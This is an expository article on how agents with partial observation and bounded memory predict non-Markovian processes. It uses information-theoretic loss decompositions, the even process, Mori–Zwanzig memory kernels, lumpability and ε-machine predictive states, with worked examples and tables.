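# Non-Markovian prediction by embedded agents with limited observation and memory

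## What does it mean for an agent to face a non-Markovian world?

Non-Markovian prediction means forecasting a process whose future depends on its past in ways that its present values do not show. A process has the Markov property, named after the mathematician Andrey Markov, when the past adds no information about the future once the present state is known. Snakes and ladders has this property because the odds of everything that comes next depend only on the square the counter is on. In chess, the arrangement of the pieces is not quite enough to determine which moves are allowed, because a king that has already moved may not castle, and the board does not show whether the king has moved.

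An agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as an animal, a robot or a trading program. Most agents see only part of the world and remember only part of what they saw. For such an agent, the future can depend on the past in ways that its current memory does not capture, even if the world as a whole is Markovian, meaning that its present state determines the probabilities of its next state. The agent then predicts worse than it would if it could see the whole state, and information theory provides a way to measure how much worse and explain why.

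### The label depends on the variables

In symbols, the Markov property is the equation

P(next | present, past) = P(next | present).

The Markov property extends naturally to longer histories. Crutchfield and Feldman, in *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*, call a process order-R Markovian if the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the last R symbols. The smallest such R is the Markov order. Independent coin tosses have order 0. Some quite simple processes have infinite Markov order because no finite R is enough.

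The same process can be non-Markovian in one description and Markovian in another. Barandes (2026), in *A Deflationary Account of Quantum Theory*, gives a very short demonstration. Take a quantity x whose next value depends on its last two values:

x(t+1) = F(x(t), x(t−1)).

Relative to x alone this law is non-Markovian, since the present value leaves the one before it still informative. Now define a second variable, y(t) = x(t−1), which simply carries the previous value along. The pair obeys

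x(t+1) = F(x(t), y(t)) and y(t+1) = x(t),

and the right-hand sides contain only present values. Nothing in the world has changed. Barandes describes the move as a trade, in which a more complicated state buys a simpler law, and he notes that it also works for laws of higher order and for random ones. Mechanics relies on the same trade. The position of a ball in flight does not settle where the ball goes next, but its position and velocity together do.

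So a process is non-Markovian only relative to a chosen set of variables, when the past still helps predict the future after the present values of those variables are known. The full state is all the variables, observed or not, that together have the Markov property. One can always define such a state by including the entire past in it. The claim that a world is Markovian underneath is therefore informative only if the full state is smaller than a complete record of the past, and it helps an agent only if the agent can access that state.

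### What the agent has to work with

An agent's history is everything it has observed and done so far. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2021) represents it as an alternating list of actions and observations that grows by one pair at every step. An agent with bounded memory and computing time cannot keep storing and reprocessing this growing list, so it maintains an agent state, which it updates from the previous agent state, the action it took and the new observation. The paper's update rule also lets the agent use random numbers it draws itself. One crude agent state is a sliding window of recent observations, in which the agent adds the newest observation and drops the oldest (*Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, 2021).

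An agent state need not have the Markov property. Dong and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs a service station with room for one customer. Fast service costs the station $0.50 per time step, and slow service costs nothing. The part of the agent state that describes the current situation records only whether a customer is present. Arrivals, however, depend on the longest service time among the last dozen customers, because slow service hurts the station's reputation. This record is the same whenever the station is empty, but the chance that a customer arrives can differ because it depends on the agent's past choices, which the record omits.

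Research on reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward, often avoids the problem of non-Markovian observations by assuming that the observation reveals the environment's hidden state. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that researchers commonly make this assumption and then use a single letter for the observation, the environment's state and the agent's state. *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes these terms. It describes the environment's state as Markovian but generally hidden from the agent, and the agent's observations as generally not Markovian.

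All of these set-ups separate the agent from its environment. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls an agent that stands outside its environment "dualistic". An embedded agent is inside its environment and made of the same stuff. It is smaller than the world it has to predict, and it would have to predict itself too. The full state of its world therefore includes the agent and its memory.

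### The even process

The even process, a standard example from information theory, has infinite Markov order with only two hidden states, A and B. From A, the world emits 0 and stays in A, or emits 1 and moves to B, each with probability 1/2. From B, it always emits 1 and returns to A. The process is called even because the number of 1s between any two 0s is even, as in the typical output 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 1 1 0.

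The hidden states form an ordinary Markov chain, but the agent sees only the symbols. Suppose it remembers the last n symbols and all of them are 1s. If an odd number of 1s has appeared since the last 0, the world is in B and the next symbol is certainly 1. If the number is even, the world is in A and the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The agent cannot tell which case it is in because the last 0 lies outside its window. A longer window makes this situation rarer, but no finite window rules it out, which is what infinite Markov order means here. According to *Spectral Simplicity of Apparent Complexity, Part II* (2017), an ordinary Markov chain would need infinitely many states to track the parity.

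Yet one bit of memory is enough, if the agent updates it properly. The bit records whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is even or odd, so the agent sets it to "even" when a 0 arrives and flips it when a 1 arrives. If the bit is even, the hidden state is A and the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If it is odd, the hidden state is B and the next symbol is certain to be 1. Crutchfield and Jurgens (2025), in *Agentic Information Theory*, follow an agent that starts without knowing the hidden state and find that it synchronises, meaning it learns the state, at the first 0 it sees. If the process starts in A or B with their long-run probabilities, that 0 takes three and a third symbols to arrive on average. From then on, the bit holds all the information in the history that helps predict the future. Its two values correspond to what are called the predictive states of the process,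 which are classes of histories that give the same probabilities for every future. Markov order measures how long a window of past symbols has to be, so it is a poor guide to how much an agent has to remember.

Crutchfield and Jurgens also analyse the golden mean process, and comparing it with the even process shows how much the Markov order depends on what the agent observes. The golden mean process has the same hidden states and probabilities as the even process, but the labels on the coin flip are swapped, so A emits 1 when it stays and 0 when it moves to B. Two 0s therefore never occur in a row. The last symbol reveals the hidden state, since a 0 always leads to B and a 1 always leads to A. This reduces the Markov order from infinity to one, even though the hidden chain is unchanged.

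### Measuring the shortfall

The effect of missing information on forecasts is usually measured with log loss. A forecaster that gave probability q to the actual outcome loses −log2 q bits, so it loses nothing if it was certain of that outcome, one bit if it gave it probability 1/2, and two bits if it gave it 1/4. A forecaster minimizes its average loss by stating the true probabilities given its information. This minimum is the conditional entropy of the outcome given that information, written H(outcome | information).

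The gap is the extra loss an agent suffers compared with a predictor that knows the full state and the true law. Let X be the next observation, S the full state and M the agent state. The fully informed predictor loses H(X | S) per step. The agent, with only M to go on, loses H(X | M) + D. Here D is the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence of the agent's forecast q from the true probabilities p given M, that is, the average of log2 [p(X | M) / q(X | M)]. It is zero if the agent's probabilities are right and positive otherwise. Now insert a third predictor between these two, one that remembers the whole history and uses it perfectly. Its loss, H(X | history), enters once with a plus and once with a minus:

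gap = [H(X | history) − H(X | S)] + [H(X | M) − H(X | history)] + D.

Two assumptions simplify the brackets.

- The full state screens off the past. Once S is known, the history adds nothing about X, so H(X | S) = H(X | S, history). This is the Markov property of the full state.
- The agent computes M from its history. M therefore adds nothing to the history, and H(X | history) = H(X | history, M).

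Each bracket is now a difference between two entropies, the second of which has one more item of information behind it. Such a difference is a mutual information, written I, and it measures how much the added item reduces uncertainty on average. By the chain rule for information, then,

gap = I(X; S | history) + I(X; history | M) + D.

The observation loss, I(X; S | history), is the information S adds about X beyond what is in the history. The memory loss, I(X; history | M), is the information the history adds about X beyond what is in the agent state M. The model loss, D, comes from predicting with the wrong probabilities. None of them can be negative. If the agent's actions influence what it sees next, the same derivation holds once every prediction is also conditioned on the action.

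The even process spends two-thirds of its time in state A, where the best forecast of the next symbol loses one bit, and one-third in state B, where it loses nothing, so a predictor that knows the hidden state loses 0.667 bits per step on average. An agent that remembers only the last symbol loses more. After a 0, which makes up a third of the output, it correctly forecasts 50–50 and loses one bit. After a 1, the two hidden states are equally likely, so another 1 follows with probability 3/4, and the correct forecast loses 0.811 bits on average. The agent's overall average is 0.874 bits per step. The observation loss is zero because a long enough history determines the hidden state, and the model loss is zero because the forecasts are correct given what the agent remembers. The whole difference of about 0.207 bits is therefore memory loss.

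The table gives the same reckoning for other agents that have watched the process for a long time.

| What the agent keeps, and how it forecasts | Log loss (bits per step) | Memory loss | Model loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity bit, correct probabilities | 0.6667 | 0 | 0 |
| Last four symbols, correct probabilities | 0.7296 | 0.0629 | 0 |
| Last two symbols, correct probabilities | 0.7925 | 0.1258 | 0 |
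| Last symbol, correct probabilities | 0.8742 | 0.2075 | 0 |
| Nothing, correct overall frequencies | 0.9183 | 0.2516 | 0 |
| Nothing, always forecasts 50–50 | 1.0000 | 0.2516 | 0.0817 |

The window rows follow from an exact formula that Crutchfield, Ellison and Riechers (2013) derived for this process in *Exact Complexity*. The memory loss halves with every two symbols added to the window because, as described above, a window fails only when it contains nothing but 1s, and the chance of that halves at the same rate. The loss never reaches zero. A window of ten symbols still loses about 0.008 bits per step, while the parity bit loses nothing.

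An agent in this position can't easily notice what it is missing. If it remembers only the last symbol, outcomes still occur as often as it predicts, but the even process seems noisier to it than it is. Crutchfield and Feldman describe more generally how an observer mistakes the regularities it misses for randomness.

A different example, Crutchfield and Feldman's simple nondeterministic source, shows observation loss. The source has three hidden states, A, B and C. From A it emits 0 and then stays or moves to B with equal probability. From B it is equally likely to emit 0 and stay or emit 1 and move to C. From C it emits 0 and moves to A or B. After seeing a 1, the observer knows that the state is C, but after the following 0s it cannot be sure whether the state is A or B, however much it remembers. A predictor with the whole history loses about 0.678 bits per step. One that knew the hidden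 state would lose 0.5, because the next symbol is uncertain only in B, where the source spends half its time. The difference of 0.178 bits is observation loss, which better memory would not reduce.

Log loss has the drawback of treating every bit of information alike. An agent may forget something that would have improved its forecasts but not changed its actions. Dong and colleagues score their agents by lost reward instead, and a memory that is poor by one measure may be adequate by the other.

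### Which limit acts on which part

Limited observation directly increases the observation loss. It is also why memory matters, since if each observation revealed the full state, an agent could keep only the latest one and have no memory loss. Limited memory increases the memory loss, and better sensors do not always help an agent with this limit. If the agent gains a new sensor but its agent state ignores the readings, the observation loss may fall because the history is richer, but the memory loss rises by the same amount and the forecasts do not improve.

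Limited bandwidth, a cap on how many bits can pass into the agent at each step, causes observation loss if the cap applies before the sensor, because the missing detail never enters the history. If the cap applies between the observation and the agent state, it causes memory loss, because the agent received the detail but didn't keep it.

Being inside the world affects all three terms. An embedded agent is smaller than its environment, which limits what it can observe and store. Model loss may also persist however long the agent learns, if no accurate description of the world fits inside it. And if the agent's forecasts influence what happens, changing a forecast also changes the true probabilities that the forecast has to match. The three-part sum still holds for any given agent as it stands, provided that the full state includes the agent's own workings, but the agent can no longer use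 it to work out how much forecasting differently would reduce its loss.

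## Why does hiding part of a Markovian world create memory, and when does it not?

When part of a Markovian world is hidden, the visible past becomes useful for prediction for two reasons. The visible part may have affected the hidden part, which later affects the visible part in turn. Past observations are also evidence about the hidden part's current state. Both effects appear in an example with one visible variable and one hidden one.

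### Eliminating a hidden variable

Let x be the variable that the agent observes and y the one that it does not, and suppose that they evolve according to

x(t+1) = a x(t) + b y(t)

y(t+1) = c x(t) + d y(t).

The pair is Markovian. To find the law for x alone, use the second equation to replace y(t) with c x(t−1) + d y(t−1), then replace y(t−1) in the same way, and continue back to the start. Putting the result into the first equation gives

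x(t+1) = a x(t) + bc [x(t−1) + d x(t−2) + d² x(t−3) + … + d^(t−1) x(0)] + b d^t y(0).

Past values of x have replaced the hidden variable, except for its starting value. The value s steps before x(t−1) has weight bc·d^s because x influences y with strength c, the effect shrinks by a factor of d for each step it stays in y, and y then passes it back to x with strength b.

The number d therefore determines how quickly the weights shrink. If d is 0.9, they halve about every 6.6 steps. If d is 0, only x(t−1) remains in the brackets, and y is a scaled copy of the previous x, like the extra variable in Barandes's two-lag example. Small weights can also add up. With a = 0.5, b = c = 0.2 and d = 0.9, the largest weight on any past value is 0.04, but over a long history the weights on past values sum to 0.4, compared with 0.5 on the present value.

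*Variational Multiscale Closures for Finite Element Discretizations Using the Mori-Zwanzig Approach* (2019) works through the same example in continuous time and stresses that going from two Markovian variables to one non-Markovian variable loses no accuracy.

### How many observations does the agent need?

The long sum suggests that the agent needs a long memory, but without noise it needs only two observations. The first equation, moved back one step, says that x(t) − a x(t−1) = b y(t−1). Two successive values of x therefore reveal the hidden value exactly, as long as b is not zero. Using this to eliminate y gives

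x(t+1) = (a + d) x(t) + (bc − ad) x(t−1).

This formula and the long sum always give the same number. The process has Markov order at most two, however slowly the weights in the sum decay.

The shorter formula also shows that past observations matter even when x has no influence on y. Setting c to zero removes the sum over past values, but the coefficient −ad on x(t−1) remains, because the hidden variable still persists from step to step and the earlier observation helps the agent work out its value.

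Floris Takens proved a much more general result of this kind in 1981. For a typical smooth deterministic system, delayed measurements of a single variable reconstruct the full state, up to a smooth change of coordinates, if there are more than twice as many measurements as the state has dimensions. *Partial Observation of Linear Systems with the Mori-Zwanzig Formalism* (Wang, Benner and Heiland, 2026) describes this delay embedding theorem as the foundation of state-space reconstruction from time series.

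The answer changes if a random shock hits the visible variable x at every step. The difference x(t) − a x(t−1) then equals b y(t−1) plus a shock, and the agent cannot separate the two. Older observations help because they provide more evidence about y. The best forecast from a very long history uses all the weights bc·d^s, none of which is zero, so the Markov order is infinite.

With the values above and normally distributed shocks, the best forecast from the latest value alone loses 0.059 bits per step more than the best forecast from the whole history. Using the latest two values reduces this memory loss to 0.044 bits, five to 0.021 and ten to 0.007. Eventually, each further value removes a fraction 1 − d², or about 19 per cent, of the remaining loss. As in the even process, however, the agent can do better than any window of recent values by keeping a single number, a running estimate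 of y. At each step it multiplies the estimate by d and adds c x(t), and the error shrinks towards zero.

Shocks to y alone do not have this effect. An agent can still calculate the previous y exactly from two observations of x. Only the newest shock remains unknown, and older observations don't help predict it. So how far back an agent needs to remember depends on where the noise enters as well as on how long the hidden variable persists.

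### The Mori–Zwanzig formalism

The physicists Hajime Mori and Robert Zwanzig developed a general way to eliminate hidden variables, which also works for nonlinear systems. It begins with a projection, a rule that turns any function of the full state into a function of the visible variables alone. Wang and colleagues use a projection that sets the hidden variables to zero. Another common projection averages over the hidden variables given the visible ones.

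The projection splits the rate of change of a visible variable into a part that depends on the present visible values and a remainder. The remainder then evolves, and as it does so, some of it becomes expressible in terms of the visible variables again. Adding up these returns over time gives an exact equation with three terms:

rate of change of x(t) = Markov term + memory term + noise term.

The Markov term depends only on the present x. The memory term is a sum over past values of x, weighted by a function called the memory kernel. The noise term depends on the hidden variables' starting values. In a continuous-time version of the two-variable example, the terms are a x(t), an integral over past values of x with kernel bc·e^(ds), and b·e^(dt)·y(0). Each corresponds to one of the three parts of the long sum above.

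The noise term contains nothing random if the underlying world is deterministic. Modellers often replace it with random noise, but *Machine learning memory kernels as closure for non-Markovian stochastic processes* (2019) notes that this requires either weak coupling between the visible and hidden parts or a wide separation between their time scales. Dropping the memory and noise terms and keeping only an average law will generally give wrong results, according to *Problem reduction, renormalization, and memory*. Even a very small memory term can matter. The simulations in *Renormalized Reduced Order Models with Memory for Long Time Prediction* (2017) were accurate only when they included it.

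An agent may not need a long memory even when the kernel fades slowly. Wang and colleagues apply the method to an oscillator, such as a mass on a spring, when the observer sees only its position. The kernel has the constant value −ω², where ω is the oscillator's frequency, so the velocity appears to depend equally on every past position. Differentiating the equation once shows that the acceleration is −ω² times the present position, so the present position and velocity are enough to predict the motion, as they are for the ball in flight.

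Wang and colleagues also tested the equation numerically on a chain of five oscillators with two hidden, and on a damped wave in a square with one quarter hidden. It reproduced the visible part to within numerical approximation error. But the calculation used the equations of the hidden part, and they acknowledge that the exact equation is not yet a model of the visible variables alone. An agent inside the world has no access to the hidden part, so it has to infer or approximate the kernel and can still incur model loss even though the method is exact.

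### Grouping states without creating memory

Sometimes hiding part of the world creates no memory. John Kemeny and Laurie Snell found the exact condition for Markov chains with finitely many states. Suppose the states fall into groups and the agent sees only which group the world is in. The sequence of groups is Markovian from every starting distribution if and only if all states in the same group have the same total probability of moving into each group. A chain that meets this condition is called strongly lumpable.

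For example, a machine might have three states: working, broken with a minor fault, and broken with a major fault. The agent sees only whether the machine works. A working machine breaks with probability 0.2 each day, and the two faults are equally likely. The table shows what happens under three repair rules.

| Daily chance of repair (minor, major) | The fault from day to day | Chance of repair on days 1, 2 and 3 of a breakdown | Is what the agent sees Markovian? |
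|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.3 | Stays the same | 0.300, 0.300, 0.300 | Yes, from any start |
| 0.5, 0.1 | Stays the same | 0.300, 0.243, 0.194 | No |
| 0.5, 0.1 | Minor or major with equal chance each day | 0.300, 0.300, 0.300 | Only from some starts |

The chain in the first row passes the Kemeny–Snell test because the hidden detail doesn't affect the chance of repair. The chain in the second row fails. The longer a breakdown lasts, the more likely the fault is major, so the chance of repair keeps falling towards 0.1. The Markov order is infinite because a window that contains only broken days does not show how long the breakdown has lasted.

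The chain in the third row also fails the test, but counting the days doesn't help an agent that saw the machine break. Each day's fault is drawn afresh, so yesterday's failure to repair the machine is no evidence about today's fault. The chance of repair would be different on the first day only if the chain started with, say, a minor fault for certain. A chain is weakly lumpable if it stays Markovian after grouping only from particular starting distributions.

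*Markov Chains and Dynamical Systems* (Attal, 2010) shows that the visible part of a deterministic world can also be memoryless. Its behaviour is exactly Markovian if it interacts with a new, independent piece of its hidden environment at each step. Under mild conditions, every Markov chain can arise this way, so the randomness in a memoryless process may come entirely from what the observer cannot see.

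The visible part may not be Markovian if it interacts with the same hidden piece more than once. In Attal's example, the visible and hidden values can each be 1 or 2, and the world cycles through the (visible, hidden) pairs (1,1), (2,1), (2,2) and (1,2). If the hidden value were drawn afresh at every step, with probability 1/4 of being 1, the next visible value would be 2 with probability 1/4, whatever its present value. The actual cycle reuses the hidden value, so the visible value after two steps always differs from the present one.

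### Fast hidden variables and self-contained levels

Few hidden parts are completely independent of their past at every step, but in many the influence of the past fades quickly. In the linear example, suppose that x barely changes while the weights bc·d^s fade. The past values that matter are then nearly equal to x(t), and their weighted sum is close to bc/(1 − d) times x(t). The memory is still there, but the agent loses very little by ignoring it. This is why a separation of time scales makes a Markovian description a good approximation.

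*Relative Entropy Revivals Caused by Memory-Induced Loss of Divisibility* (Nakagawa, 2026) examines what happens when this separation breaks down, using models with two or three states whose memory fades exponentially at a rate γ. Nakagawa uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the probabilities are from their long-run values. This divergence cannot increase in an ordinary Markov chain that satisfies detailed balance, meaning that each transition is as frequent as its reverse in the long run.

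With memory, the distance can rise again after falling. Nakagawa's rule of thumb is that this happens when the memory lasts about as long as the system takes to settle, or longer. For two states, the equations reduce to those of a damped spring, and the distance reaches zero and then rises again whenever γ is less than four times the rate of settling. A forecaster who assumed a Markov chain would wrongly expect steady convergence.

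Large-scale variables are also sometimes no harder to predict when the small-scale details are hidden. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, give the example of a computer executing the command c = a + b. The value of c depends on the values of a and b, and the details of the transistors make no difference. They call a large-scale process informationally closed if its own past predicts its future as well as the complete small-scale past does. If the small-scale description is the full state of a Markovian world, an agent that sees only a closed process has no observation loss.

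An informationally closed process may still take a great deal of memory to predict, because closure means only that finer observations would not improve predictions made from the whole history. The output of the even process, for example, is closed even though its Markov order is infinite. Closure doesn't guarantee good forecasts either. Pure noise is closed, as Rosas and colleagues point out, because its future can't be predicted at any level.

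Rosas and colleagues link closure to lumpability by grouping the predictive states of the small-scale process. Strongly lumpable groupings correspond to informationally closed levels. Weakly lumpable groupings guarantee only what they call computational closure, in which the large-scale predictive states are a coarser version of the small-scale ones. Computational closure is more fragile because it can fail when the system moves away from its long-run distribution. After an unusual disturbance, an agent that relies on it could find that a large-scale variable's past no longer predicts its future.

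### Adding variables to remove memory

Adding variables can remove the memory created by eliminating others, as in Barandes's two-lag example. Physicists call this a Markovian embedding. In Nakagawa's equations, one extra set of variables stores an exponentially weighted average of past probabilities, so the original variables depend on the past only through the present value of this average. If the kernel is a sum of K exponentials, K extra variables are enough for each visible one, according to *Field master equation theory of the self-excited Hawkes process* (2020).

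*Dynamics of non-Markovian systems* (2024) explains that an embedding with a finite number of such variables is only approximate unless the kernel decays exponentially. But *Markovian embedding of non-Markovian superdiffusion* (2009) notes that a fairly small number of exponentials can approximate a kernel that decays much more slowly, as a power of time.

These embeddings are far from unique. The noiseless linear example depends only on a + d and bc − ad, so very different hidden worlds produce exactly the same x:

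- With a = 0.5, d = 0.9 and bc = 0.04, the weights on the past halve about every 6.6 steps.
- With a = d = 0.7 and bc = 0.08, they halve about every 1.9 steps.
- With a = 1.4, d = 0 and bc = −0.41, only one past value has any weight.

With a suitable starting value of y, each of these worlds gives the same observations forever. Shocks to x would let the agent learn a, d and the product bc from a long record, but not b and c separately, because measuring y in different units changes both without changing their product. *Markovian embedding of non-Markovian superdiffusion* makes the same point for a particle with memory, where infinitely many different enlarged processes reduce to the same equation.

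### Is the memory in the world or in the description?

All embeddings that reproduce a visible process give the same probability for the next observation given the visible history. So once the agent's observations are fixed, it is a fact about the world that older ones help predict the next, whichever hidden variables we choose. The embeddings differ in what carries the influence of the past, and the visible record alone may not be enough to determine which is correct.

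Barandes (2026) cautions in *Pilot-Wave Theories as Hidden Markov Models* that the added variables are typically abstract, unobservable in principle and open to many mathematical redefinitions. He contrasts them with the hidden causes in causal modelling, which researchers usually regard as physical things that an incomplete model has left out. This distinction doesn't affect forecasts of the variables the agent already observes, but it matters if the agent might gain a new sensor or intervene in the hidden part.

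Thermodynamics gives some reason to treat certain hidden variables as physical. In the survey *Quo vadis, stochastic thermodynamics?*, Korbel, Kolchinsky and colleagues (2026) describe experiments that track a molecular motor's position but not its consumption of chemical fuel. The observed motion has memory because the fuel consumption is hidden. They also describe experiments with tiny particles in viscoelastic fluids, which are partly elastic and so respond to earlier motion. Experimenters used feedback to extract work from the fluid's hidden degrees of freedom. Since these hidden variables store usable energy, it is hard to see them as merely part of a description.

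Even here, the choice of embedding can be ambiguous, and Korbel and colleagues warn that this affects the thermodynamic interpretation. Physical assumptions can narrow the choice. In *Markovian thermodynamics of non-Markovian Langevin equations*, Dechant and Kanazawa (2026) study noisy equations of motion with memory. If the memory is linear and satisfies detailed balance with the noise, they identify a unique thermodynamic structure and define an entropy production, a measure of irreversibility, that never decreases with time. An entropy production defined directly from the non-Markovian motion may decrease.

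A model can also predict the visible part well while being badly wrong about the hidden part. In a doctoral thesis, *Coupled and Hidden Degrees of Freedom in Stochastic Thermodynamics*, Ehrich (2020) modelled a microscopic swimmer whose movement closely resembles a standard kind of random self-propelled motion. Approximating the swimmer by that standard motion greatly underestimates the energy it dissipates, because the swimming mechanism is hidden. The approximation could be good enough for an agent that only needs to predict the swimmer's path, but not for one that has to supply its fuel.

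### Memory that appears late

Burgarth, Facchi and colleagues (2020) show in *Hidden non-Markovianity in open quantum systems* that a finite record of experience may not reveal to an agent that it needs memory. They study a two-level quantum system, such as a simple light emitter, coupled to a field that it cannot control. They call the system's evolution Markovian if the same time-independent law governs it throughout, so that evolving for two periods in succession is equivalent to evolving for their combined length.

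In one of their examples, the emitter sits in a waveguide, a channel for light, with a mirror at one end. Until light has had time to reach the mirror and return, the emitter's excitation decays exactly as it would without the mirror. The decay changes when the reflected light arrives. If the distance to the mirror is a whole number of half-wavelengths, some of the light stays trapped between the mirror and the emitter, and the excitation never fully decays. The delay can be arbitrarily long, and the earlier decay contains no small deviations that would reveal the mirror.

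The same thing can happen without quantum mechanics. Suppose x influences itself through a hidden delay line that starts empty and returns each value T steps later. An agent can predict the next x from the present one alone until the first value emerges from the line. After that, it also needs a value from T steps earlier. An agent whose memoryless forecasts have all succeeded so far therefore can't rule out a delay longer than the time it has been observing.

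Burgarth and colleagues conclude that observing the system for a finite time cannot establish that it is Markovian without further knowledge of the environment or some intervention. The agent in the waveguide could determine whether the emitter's behavior is Markovian by finding out how far away the mirror is, but watching the emitter for longer would help only once the light had returned.

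## How much memory would exact prediction need?

An agent that discards old observations can still avoid memory loss if it keeps all the information they contain about the future. It can do this by maintaining a belief state, the probability distribution over the world's hidden states given the whole history. If the agent knows the law of its world, it can update its belief without going back to old observations. But storing the belief exactly can take unlimited memory, even if the world has only two hidden states.

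### Updating a belief

Suppose that the agent gives each hidden state i probability b(i), and that a world in state i emits symbol x and moves to state j with probability P(x, j | i). When the agent sees x, it calculates its new belief in three steps:

1. For each i and j, it multiplies b(i) by P(x, j | i).
2. For each j, it adds up these products over all i, which gives the probability that the world emitted x and moved to j.
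3. It divides each of these sums by their total, so that the new probabilities add up to one.

In symbols,

new b(j) = Σᵢ b(i) P(x, j | i) / P(x),

where P(x) is the total from the last step. This total is also the probability that the agent gave to x before seeing it, so the same calculation supplies the forecast. Before its first observation, the agent can use the long-run probabilities of the hidden states as its belief. If it acts on the world, P(x, j | i) also depends on the action it has just taken.

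An agent that watches the even process in this way only has four possible beliefs. It starts by giving state B probability 1/3, and until it sees a 0, each 1 switches this probability between 1/3 and 1/2. The first 0 reveals the state, and from then on the agent's probability for B is always 0 or 1.

The agent's beliefs are Markovian even though the observations of the even process are not. Once the hidden state is known, the past gives no further information about the future, so the agent can forecast any future by averaging over the hidden states, weighted by its current probabilities for them. *Ultimate limit on learning non-Markovian behavior* (2023) states formally that the future depends on the history only through the belief. The current belief therefore determines the probabilities of the next observation, and the belief and that observation together determine the next belief, with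 no need for earlier beliefs. This is another case of Barandes's trade, in which a more complicated state allows a simpler law.

The argument assumes that the agent uses the true probabilities P(x, j | i). If the agent uses wrong probabilities, the update produces a wrong belief, and old observations may contain information that would improve that belief.

### Predictive states

Beliefs are about hidden states, and worlds with very different hidden states can produce the same observations. Predictive states avoid this ambiguity because the observations alone define them. Each predictive state is a class of histories that give the same probabilities for every future. These states and the transitions between them form a model called an ε-machine, which *Identifiability of finite-state ε-machines from finite summaries* (2026) describes as a canonical alternative to general hidden Markov models.

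In an ε-machine, the current state and the next symbol determine the next state. A model with this property is called unifilar, and an agent that tracks a single state needs the property to know which state comes next after each symbol. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021), in *Divergent Predictive States*, describe the ε-machine as the smallest unifilar model of a process.

They measure its memory by the statistical complexity, the entropy of the predictive states:

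C = −Σ p(s) log2 p(s),

where p(s) is the long-run share of time that the process spends in predictive state s. For the even process, whose two predictive states have shares of 2/3 and 1/3, the statistical complexity is 0.918 bits.

Two histories that lead to the same belief always belong to the same predictive state, because the belief determines every forecast. But histories that lead to different beliefs can also share a predictive state. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2020), in *Shannon Entropy Rate of Hidden Markov Processes*, describe a machine with two hidden states whose output is a series of coin tosses. In one version, each tail divides the agent's probability for one hidden state by three, and each head divides its probability for the other by three. Every sequence of tosses leads to a different belief, and the beliefs trace out the Cantor set, the fractal that remains after repeatedly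 removing the middle third of every interval. The next toss has the same probabilities in both hidden states, however, so all these beliefs give the same forecast. The process therefore has one predictive state and a statistical complexity of zero.

An agent can therefore ignore its belief if it only forecasts the tosses, but not if its reward depends on the hidden state. Jurgens and Crutchfield also suggest testing for such redundancy by checking whether each belief gives different probabilities for the next symbol. If so, no two beliefs belong to the same predictive state. They leave open how to find the smallest model in general when there are infinitely many beliefs.

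### Two hidden states, infinitely many predictive states

The simple nonunifilar source has hidden states A and B. From A, it emits 1 and then stays or moves to B, each with probability 1/2. From B, it emits 1 and stays, or emits 0 and returns to A, each with probability 1/2. It is the earlier example of observation loss, with 0 and 1 swapped and two of the three hidden states merged because they behave identically.

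Let b be the agent's probability for B. The agent expects a 0 with probability b/2. If a 0 appears, the source must have moved from B to A, so b becomes 0. If a 1 appears, the update rule gives

new b = (1/2) / (1 − b/2) = 1 / (2 − b).

Starting from b = 0, successive 1s take b to 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. After a 0 followed by n ones, b is n/(n+1).

| Number of 1s since the last 0 | Probability of B | Chance that the next symbol is 0 | Long-run share of time |
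|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 3/16 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 2/5 | 5/64 |
| n | n/(n+1) | n/(2(n+1)) | (n+1)/2^(n+2) |

The chance of a 0 keeps rising towards 1/2 without reaching it, so it differs for every n, and each count is a separate predictive state. The two hidden states can't replace these predictive states because the source isn't unifilar. A 1 emitted from A may lead to A or B, and the agent doesn't see which.

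A process can have finitely many predictive states even when the count is unbounded. In *Informational and Causal Architecture of Discrete-Time Renewal Processes*, Marzen and Crutchfield (2014) study processes in which events separate quiet periods of random length, as the 0s do here. They identify a class with arbitrarily long quiet periods but finitely many predictive states. For example, if the chance of an event stops changing after the tenth quiet step, the agent can stop counting there.

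The simple nonunifilar source has infinitely many predictive states, but its statistical complexity is finite because the source rarely reaches the higher counts. Runs of ten or more 1s take up about 0.6 per cent of the time. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) gives the complexity as about 2.71 bits. A machine that generates the process needs just one bit, since it has two equally common hidden states and its transitions can be random. An exact predictor needs more memory because it has to track differences between histories that the generator doesn't need to store.

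Little of what the predictor stores is about the future. The probabilities in the table imply that this source's entire past shares only about 0.15 bits of information with its entire future. *Way More Than the Sum of Their Parts* (2025) calls the difference between the statistical complexity and this shared information the crypticity, which is about 2.56 bits here. The predictor needs these extra bits because the count that matters may depend on which symbols come next, and it doesn't know those in advance.

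A finite statistical complexity also does not guarantee that a memory of fixed size is enough, because statistical complexity is an average and a count can exceed the capacity of any register. An agent that fits finite models to the source's output will repeatedly have reason to enlarge them. *Bayesian Structural Inference for Hidden Processes* (2013) fitted unifilar models with one to five states to this source and predicted that the estimated statistical complexity would increase with the amount of data.

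### When beliefs keep multiplying

In the simple nonunifilar source, every 0 erases the effect of everything before it. Without such resets, each observation may turn every possible belief into a different new one, so the number of beliefs can double with each binary symbol. Jurgens and Crutchfield conclude in *Divergent Predictive States* that finite hidden Markov chains generically need an uncountable infinity of predictive states, too many to list even in an infinite sequence. They base this general claim on the statistician David Blackwell's work in the 1950s and support it with examples rather than a new proof.

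One of their examples amounts to tracking an object that moves among three rooms with an unreliable sensor. At each step, the object moves to each of the other two rooms with probability x, and otherwise stays where it is. The sensor then reports the right room with probability α, and otherwise is equally likely to report either of the other two. If x is 1/3, the agent has only three possible beliefs, because the object's position doesn't depend on where it was before. If α is 1/3, the agent has only one, because the sensor's reports contain no information. For nearly all other values, the beliefs fill out a fractal or continuous region.

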